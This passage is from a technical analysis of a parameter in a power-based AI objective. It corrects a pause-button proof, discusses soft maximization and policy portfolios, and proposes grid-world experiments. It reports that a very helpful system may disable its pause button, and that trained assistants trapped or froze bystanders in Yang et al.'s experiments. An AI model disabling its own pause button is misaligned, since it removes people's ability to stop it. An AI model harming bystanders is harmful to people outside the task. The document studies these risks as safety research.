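Their proof appears to mix two scales. It defines the user's power in bits but then calculates penalties of the form y^(−ξη), which is correct only if y is a number of options. For bits the penalty should be 2^(−ξηy). With d = y − x and κ = ξη, the corrected condition for enabling the pause button is

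γp < (1 − 2^(−κ)) / (2^(κ(d−1)) − 2^(−κ)).

Heitzig and Potham report that the system enables the button if p is below about 1/11, for y = 100, x = 90 and γ = 0.99. Their formula gives that threshold when ξη = 1, but the corrected formula gives about 1/1,013. The threshold is lower because 10 bits of help multiply the user's options by 1,024, so a pause takes away far more than the button adds.

The paper's general conclusion still holds that the system allows pausing unless pauses are too frequent or its help is too valuable. But the error makes the result look much less dependent on ξ than it is. Raising ξη from 1 to 2 lowers the acceptable p only from 9.2% to 8.8% in the published version, but to about 1 in 346,000 in the corrected version.

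The results are less extreme when the system helps less. If it at most doubles the user's options, it leaves the button enabled at every ξ. If it multiplies them by four, it accepts pauses up to 34% of the time at ξη = 1 and 20% at ξη = 2. If it multiplies them by eight, the limits are 14% and 5%. So a higher ξ, chosen to promote equality, makes a very useful system more likely to disable its pause button. A developer who wants people to keep control of such a system would be safer requiring a working pause button separately.

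### Soft maximization

Heitzig and Potham do not want the system always to take the action with the highest score, because their measure of power may leave out something important. Under their soft maximization, the odds of choosing action a over action b are

2^(β(Q_a − Q_b)),

where Q is the long-term score and β sets how strongly the system favors better actions. For a choice between two lasting outcomes with η = 1 (and no extra aversion to uncertainty), the difference in Q is simply the difference in P. The system then chooses between Ana's and Ben's two outcomes, (1, 10) and (2, 2) bits, without any sudden reversal. With β = 5, the value in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 simulation, it picks the equal outcome 18% of the time at ξ = 0.5, just over 50% at ξ = 1 and 97% at ξ = 2.

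Raising ξ changes the system's choices even when they affect only one person, so part of the change is unrelated to inequality. For one person, P = ξI, so a higher ξ enlarges every difference in that person's power and makes the system favor the option it rates higher more strongly. In the example with the mistaken commands, when ξ = 1, a system with β = 5 is 2.2 times as likely to ask for one confirmation as to act immediately. When ξ = 3, it is 10.6 times as likely. If it can either leave its only user with 2 options or reduce them to 1 for no benefit, it chooses the reduction 3% of the time at ξ = 1 and about once in 33,000 times at ξ = 3.

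For a single person, raising ξ from 1 to 3 has the same effect as raising β from 5 to 15. The sharper choices that result are good when the measure is right, but when it is wrong they remove some of the protection soft maximization was meant to provide.

A large population has the opposite effect. Suppose Ana is one of 1,001 people and the other 1,000 have 16 options each. At ξ = 1, cutting her from 2 options to 1 raises the sum of X^(−ξ) only from 63 to 63.5, so a system with β = 5 would make this pointless cut 49% of the time. At ξ = 3, it would do so about 0.2% of the time with 1,000 other people, but almost 50% of the time with a million.

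The independence axiom guarantees that leaving Ana alone ranks higher however many other people there are, but it doesn't keep the odds constant. The odds depend on the size of the difference, which shrinks as the population grows. A developer could raise β along with the population, or base the odds on the sum itself instead of its logarithm, so that people whom the action does not affect would cancel out. But a common delay multiplies the whole sum, so it would change odds based on the sum, whereas it does not change the odds in Heitzig and Potham's logarithmic version.

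### Separating the two roles of ξ

A developer can remove the unintended sharpening by dividing P by ξ. The 2026 axioms allow this because they determine P only up to a positive constant factor. Heitzig and Potham set this factor to 1 and say that this makes bits the unit. With one person, however, the factor must be 1/ξ for P to equal that person's bits.

The table uses the assistant's two projects again, with β = 5 and η = 1, and shows how often the assistant would help the analyst and the trainee instead of the manager.

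| ξ | Using P | Using P divided by ξ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% | 37% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 55% |
| 1 | 82% | 82% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 88% |

With the original P, a low ξ makes the assistant choose almost at random, because every distribution gets nearly the same score as ξ approaches zero. A developer who saw it help the manager half the time might wrongly conclude that it gave equal weight to both projects' benefits. After the division, a low ξ makes the assistant clearly prefer the manager. At high ξ, the probability of helping the trainee levels off at about 88%, which follows from β = 5 and the difference between the trainee having 2 and 3 options.

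Dividing by ξ also removes ξ from the calculations about the pill, the car and the pause button, which then depend on η alone. But the division weakens the protection that came from sharper choices. In the group of 1,001 people, the system at ξ = 3 would now take away Ana's last choice 12% of the time instead of 0.2%, so the developer would have to set β with such cases in mind.

The relation between the two parameters still matters when several people's power changes over time, but some choices depend only on η. Suppose Ana and Ben can either alternate, with one having 2 options and the other 4 each day, or both have 2 today and 4 tomorrow. Without discounting, the original formula ranks alternation higher when η is above 1 and lower when η is below 1. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham found it natural to prefer alternation and required η to exceed 1, but their 2026 axioms allow any positive η.

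After the division, the comparison is between η and ξ. The system prefers alternation if η is greater and the shared bad day if ξ is greater. A developer who wants strong protection for the weak at each moment (ξ = 3) but only moderate caution about a single user's risks (η = 1) will therefore get a system that prefers everyone doing badly on the same day to people taking turns.

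## What simulations of learning agents show

In a small model, we can calculate an AI system's best choice exactly. A system that learns by trial and error may miss that choice, so changing ξ could affect its behavior differently than it affects the calculated choice. As of early December 2026, no published simulation seems to test this for human power. The closest experiments either vary the exponent but measure ordinary rewards, or measure people's power but keep the exponent fixed.

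### A few policies for every exponent

*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) studies programs that learn from rewards when each action affects several people or groups differently. Kim and colleagues score a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation, by the generalized mean of the groups' total rewards, with exponents from minus infinity to 1. If the rewards were effective numbers of goals, this range would cover every ξ from −1 upward.

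A *portfolio* is a small set of policies that contains, for every exponent, at least one policy that reaches at least a fraction α of the best attainable score. Finding a portfolio is an alternative to recommending a single exponent. With α = 0.9, someone who picks an exponent later can choose a policy from the portfolio and lose at most 10% of the best attainable score.

The algorithm starts with the best policy at a very low exponent. It then looks for a higher exponent up to which that policy is still good enough, finds the best policy there, and repeats until it reaches 1. It finds each new exponent by repeatedly halving the remaining range. The search works because a policy's score never falls as the exponent rises. For example, if a policy's score at p = −5 is at least α times the best attainable score at p = −1, the policy is good enough everywhere between the two.

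For the assistant's two projects in the office and α = 0.6, the algorithm would start at p ≈ −2.2, where helping the analyst and the trainee is best. At p = 1, that project scores only 36% of what helping the manager does, which is below α, so the portfolio has to include both projects.

#### The starting exponent

The algorithm doesn't have to search all the way down to minus infinity, because one policy is good enough for every exponent below

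p₀ = −ln N / ln(1/α),

where N is the number of people or groups. To see why, take an exponent of −q. The average of X^(−q) is at least 1/N times the worst-off person's X^(−q), so the generalized mean is at most N^(1/q) times the smallest value. At q = ln N / ln(1/α), this factor is exactly 1/α. From there down, the score is always within a factor α of the worst-off person's level, and the policy that is best at p₀ loses at most a fraction 1 − α of the best attainable score.

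For two people and α = 0.9, this gives −0.693/0.105, or about −6.6. For 100 people, it gives −4.605/0.105, or about −44. For power, this means a single policy would be good enough for every ξ above about 6.6 with two people and above about 44 with 100. With the same α and 8.2 billion people, the threshold is about 217. With two people and α = 0.99, it is about 69.

These limits are worst-case guarantees, and behavior often stops changing well before ξ reaches them. When the assistant chooses between its two projects, its choice stays the same for all ξ above 0.24.

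#### How many policies are enough

Kim and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the portfolio. Let κ be the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. Their proof implies that the algorithm needs at most

1 + 2 ln κ / ln(1/α)

policies. Apart from the last step, it adds a policy only when the best attainable score has risen by a factor of at least 1/√α since the previous one, and the total rise can't exceed κ. For κ = 10 and α = 0.9 the limit is 44 policies. If people could have anywhere from 1 to 1,024 effective goals, it would be 132. The number of people does not matter for this limit.

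The portfolios in the experiments were much smaller, with ten policies at most. Kim and colleagues used three test domains:

- In the taxi domain, a simulated driver on a 6 × 6 grid serves four routes but can carry only one passenger at a time, so serving one route means neglecting the others.
- In the disaster domain, an agency divides a limited amount of aid among 12 groups of neighborhoods, whose needs may grow if they have to wait.
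- The health domain uses real data from ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit that sends automated voice messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Health workers can call only some of them each week, and the policy decides whom to call. The simulation covers 2,100 women over 12 weeks.

The table shows the lowest fraction of the best attainable score that each portfolio reached at any of the exponents tested.

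| Domain | 1 policy | 2 policies | 3 policies | Largest portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 71% | 90% | 94% | 100% with 5 |
| Health calls | 92% | 98% | 98% | 100% with 7 |
| Taxi | 66% | 61% | 97% | 99% with 10 |

Policies picked at random did much worse, reaching 63% with five policies in the disaster domain and 67% with seven in the health domain. Picking exponents at random and finding the best policy for each worked better in those two domains, but in the taxi domain it reached at most 67%, even with ten policies. This is probably because most random exponents fall in the wrong part of the range. With four routes and α = 0.9, the range runs from about −13 to 1, so only 7% of random picks are above 0. A developer who tests several values of ξ should therefore space them closely at the low end and widely at the high end.

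Only the taxi experiment trained new policies for different exponents. In the other two domains, the algorithm chose from fixed sets of policies, with 10,000 for disaster aid and 200 for health calls. Those results show how few policies from a set are enough, but not how learning responds to the exponent. Learning also made the guarantee less reliable. A taxi portfolio of eight policies with a target of 90% reached only 87%, which Kim and colleagues attributed to randomness in training and the difficulty of finding the exact optimal policy.

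Training for many exponents also takes a lot of computation. The algorithm had to solve the taxi problem 144 times to find its ten policies. Kim and colleagues offer a method that needs less computation. It tries the starting exponent, then 1, and then repeatedly splits the interval that the existing policies seem to cover worst. With three rounds of training it reached 92% in the taxi domain, while the full algorithm needed 44 rounds to reach 97%.

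### Similar scores, different beneficiaries

In the health domain, a single policy reaches at least 92% of the best score at every exponent tested. Kim and colleagues also compare how three policies for the same program, a portfolio found with α = 0.60, affect women of different ages and levels of education. The three policies favor different groups, which a manager who looked only at scores might miss, concluding that the exponent hardly matters. They present this comparison as the main use of a portfolio, since staff can look at who gains under each policy instead of arguing about an abstract exponent.

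A policy can score only slightly lower and still leave someone much worse off. Suppose 100 people have 10 options each, and a policy leaves one of them with a single option. At ξ = 1, the harmonic mean falls from 10 to about 9.2, so the policy reaches 92% of the original score and would count as near-optimal with α = 0.9. At ξ = 2, it would reach only 71%. Because the generalized mean is anonymous, swapping the outcomes of older and younger women doesn't change a policy's score at any exponent, as long as the groups count equally.

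The algorithm can even leave out the only equal option. In the earlier example of a stock of resources, giving everything to one person leaves that person with 2 options and the other with 1, while equal shares give each about 1.19. With α = 0.8, the algorithm starts at p ≈ −3.1, where giving everything to one person is best and scores about 1.21. That is just over 80% of the best score at p = 1, so the algorithm stops with only that policy in its portfolio. It leaves out equal shares, although they are best for every ξ above 3.52.

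This also explains how two of Kim and colleagues' statements fit together. They prove that keeping the same policy after a small change in the exponent loses little, but they also warn that such a change can lead to a dramatically different best policy. At the exponent where the best policy switches, the old and new policies have equal scores, even if they treat people very differently. A developer who wants the portfolio to show every serious choice could add a second test. For example, the test could require that, for any exponent, the portfolio include a policy that gives every group an outcome within a set amount of what it would get under the best policy.

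#### Scoring each run or the average

The experiments also differ in when they apply the generalized mean. In the taxi domain, Kim and colleagues score each run and then average the scores. In the other two, they average each group's rewards over many runs and then score the averages. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two people gets the whole stock. The first method gives a score of 1.33 at ξ = 1, the same as without the coin toss. The second gives 1.5, because each person has 1.5 options on average. The second method therefore gives a fair lottery the same score as an equal distribution, even though one person always gets nothing extra.

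Heitzig and Potham's formula is closer to the first method, since it combines people's power in each state of the world before averaging over what might happen. The health and disaster results may therefore understate how much the choice of exponent would matter under their formula.

The disaster domain also differs in counting 12 groups equally, although the smallest has 36 people and the largest 2,782. If both groups do equally well, each resident of the smallest counts about 77 times as much as a resident of the largest. Heitzig and Potham's anonymity axiom would rule this out because it applies to individual people.

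### Helping one person at another's expense

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found that assistants took power from bystanders in 27–96% of generated environments, in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, which also appeared as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. In their grid worlds, a simulated user and a bystander each try to reach a goal. An assistant that knows neither goal learns to increase only the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues estimate empowerment by how much a person's first move affects where they end up several steps later, assuming everyone otherwise moves at random.

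In one layout, the user starts in a corner behind boxes. The assistant frees the user by pushing a box into a hallway, which traps the bystander. Stepping aside would have helped the user just as much, but the assistant's objective did not favor that option. In another version, the assistant can freeze the bystander for four steps, and it does so more often as training progresses.

The range of 27–96% covers eight conditions, and both extremes come from versions in which the assistant can freeze the bystander. These percentages do not measure how often the problem would arise in an ordinary office, because the program that generates the layouts starts the user where boxes can block the way out, and Yang and colleagues say that disempowerment requires a bottleneck. Within such layouts, however, the result was robust. They moved the key and the goal around one layout to produce 110 variants,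 and the bystander lost power in 106 of them. The other four had the goal in the hallway, where the assistant could not push the box.

Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant in those 106 layouts to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. The bystander's power increased in 52% of the layouts and did not change significantly in the other 48%. The bystander also reached the goal more often, but the user reached it less often than with an assistant that served only the user.

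Empowerment is measured in bits, so this sum corresponds to ξ = 0. The experiment therefore compares giving the bystander no weight with giving both people's bits equal weight. Including the bystander changes the result a great deal, but the experiment does not test whether any ξ above 0 would change it further.

A higher ξ might even bring back some of the harm. In the layout with the hallway, the bystander starts with more power than the trapped user. Suppose the user has 1 bit and the bystander has 3, and an action would raise the user to 2 and lower the bystander to 1.5. The sum falls from 4 bits to 3.5, so an assistant that maximizes the sum would refuse. At ξ = 1, the sum of X^(−ξ) falls from 0.625 to about 0.604, so Heitzig and Potham's system would take the action and halve the bystander's bits. An egalitarian may well approve, since the user was worse off. The share of layouts in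 which a bystander loses power is therefore a poor measure of an assistant's fairness, and researchers would also have to report how much power each person had at the start.

Yang and colleagues regard the user's loss as a serious drawback, because their assistant is supposed to work for the user. They also suggest that accepting the loss might better serve the wider interests of society. No value of ξ can settle whether to accept it, because the formula gives equally powerful people equal weight, even if one of them is the user.

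### One human and a locked door

The experiment in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper tests whether a robot can learn to empower someone at all. A human in a small grid world can't get through a locked door. The robot does not know which cell the human wants to reach and treats every open cell as a possible goal. It first learns a model of how the human would pursue each goal, then learns its own behavior from the resulting measure of power.

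Heitzig and Potham trained the robot five times with different random seeds. Each time, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way so the human could pass. They had not rewarded these steps individually, so the result supports their claim that a robot can learn to give useful help from a measure of human power, without knowing the human's goal.

The experiment used ξ = 1, but it included only one human, so ξ affected the rewards only through the product ξη, which was 1.1. Setting ξ to 0.5 and η to 2.2 would have produced the same rewards. For ξ to have an effect of its own, the experiment would need at least two people and a choice between helping one and helping the other.

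### The missing experiment

In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham announced a companion paper on estimating their measures at larger scale and testing the approach empirically. They also called for research on how the parameters affect behavior. The companion paper does not seem to have appeared yet, and there does not seem to be any other simulation that varies ξ with several people.

Researchers could begin with a grid-world version of the office, with rooms as goals and two sets of doors in place of the assistant's two projects. The robot would have time to open only one set. In the exact model, the better choice changes at ξ ≈ 0.24. If a trained robot changed its behavior at a very different value, the learning process would be distorting the parameter. The experiment should also include the stock of resources, to test whether a robot that learns step by step gets stuck at the unequal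 split.

The researchers would learn little from layouts in which the same plan is best at every value of ξ, however many they tested. In a small grid world, they can calculate everyone's power under each plan exactly, then keep the layouts in which the best plan changes as ξ varies, including some in which it changes more than once.

For each layout, researchers could train robots at ξ values such as 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, with the sum of bits as a comparison. They would have to divide P by ξ and keep η and β fixed, so that changing ξ does not also change how the robot treats a single person. They would also need several training runs for each value, because two robots with the same ξ may behave differently by chance.

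For the same reason as in the health example, the researchers should report not only scores but also how many bits each person ends up with, how often somebody loses their last choice, and how often people reach the goals they actually have. They could also score each robot at the other values of ξ. Suppose a robot trained at ξ = 1 scored nearly as well at ξ = 3 as one trained at ξ = 3, but the two robots left different people without a choice. The value of ξ would then seem unimportant from the scores but important from the outcomes.

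A second set of runs should vary other parts of the design, such as the list of possible goals, the discount factor and the model of human behavior. Without such a comparison, a developer cannot tell whether to put more effort into the inequality-aversion parameter or into these other choices.

Much of the software already exists, since Yang and colleagues have released their test suite. Training one assistant in one of its layouts takes about three minutes on a single graphics card, so training five assistants at each of six settings in each of 110 layouts would take about a week. Training with Heitzig and Potham's measure would take longer because the robot has to estimate how well each person could attain each possible goal.

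For larger worlds, *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates empowerment by the number of skills an agent could carry out from its current state. Its agents learned to build a house in the game Crafter. But those agents increase their own control over the world, so measuring the power of the people an agent is helping would require adapting the method.

Simulated people behave only as researchers program them to. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) provides tools for running grid-world experiments in which real people interact with AI agents and with one another. Participants could play the manager, the analyst and the trainee while robots with different values of ξ assist them. This would show whether people with more measured power attain more of their goals, and whether the trainee notices any difference between a robot with ξ = 0.3 and one with ξ = 3.
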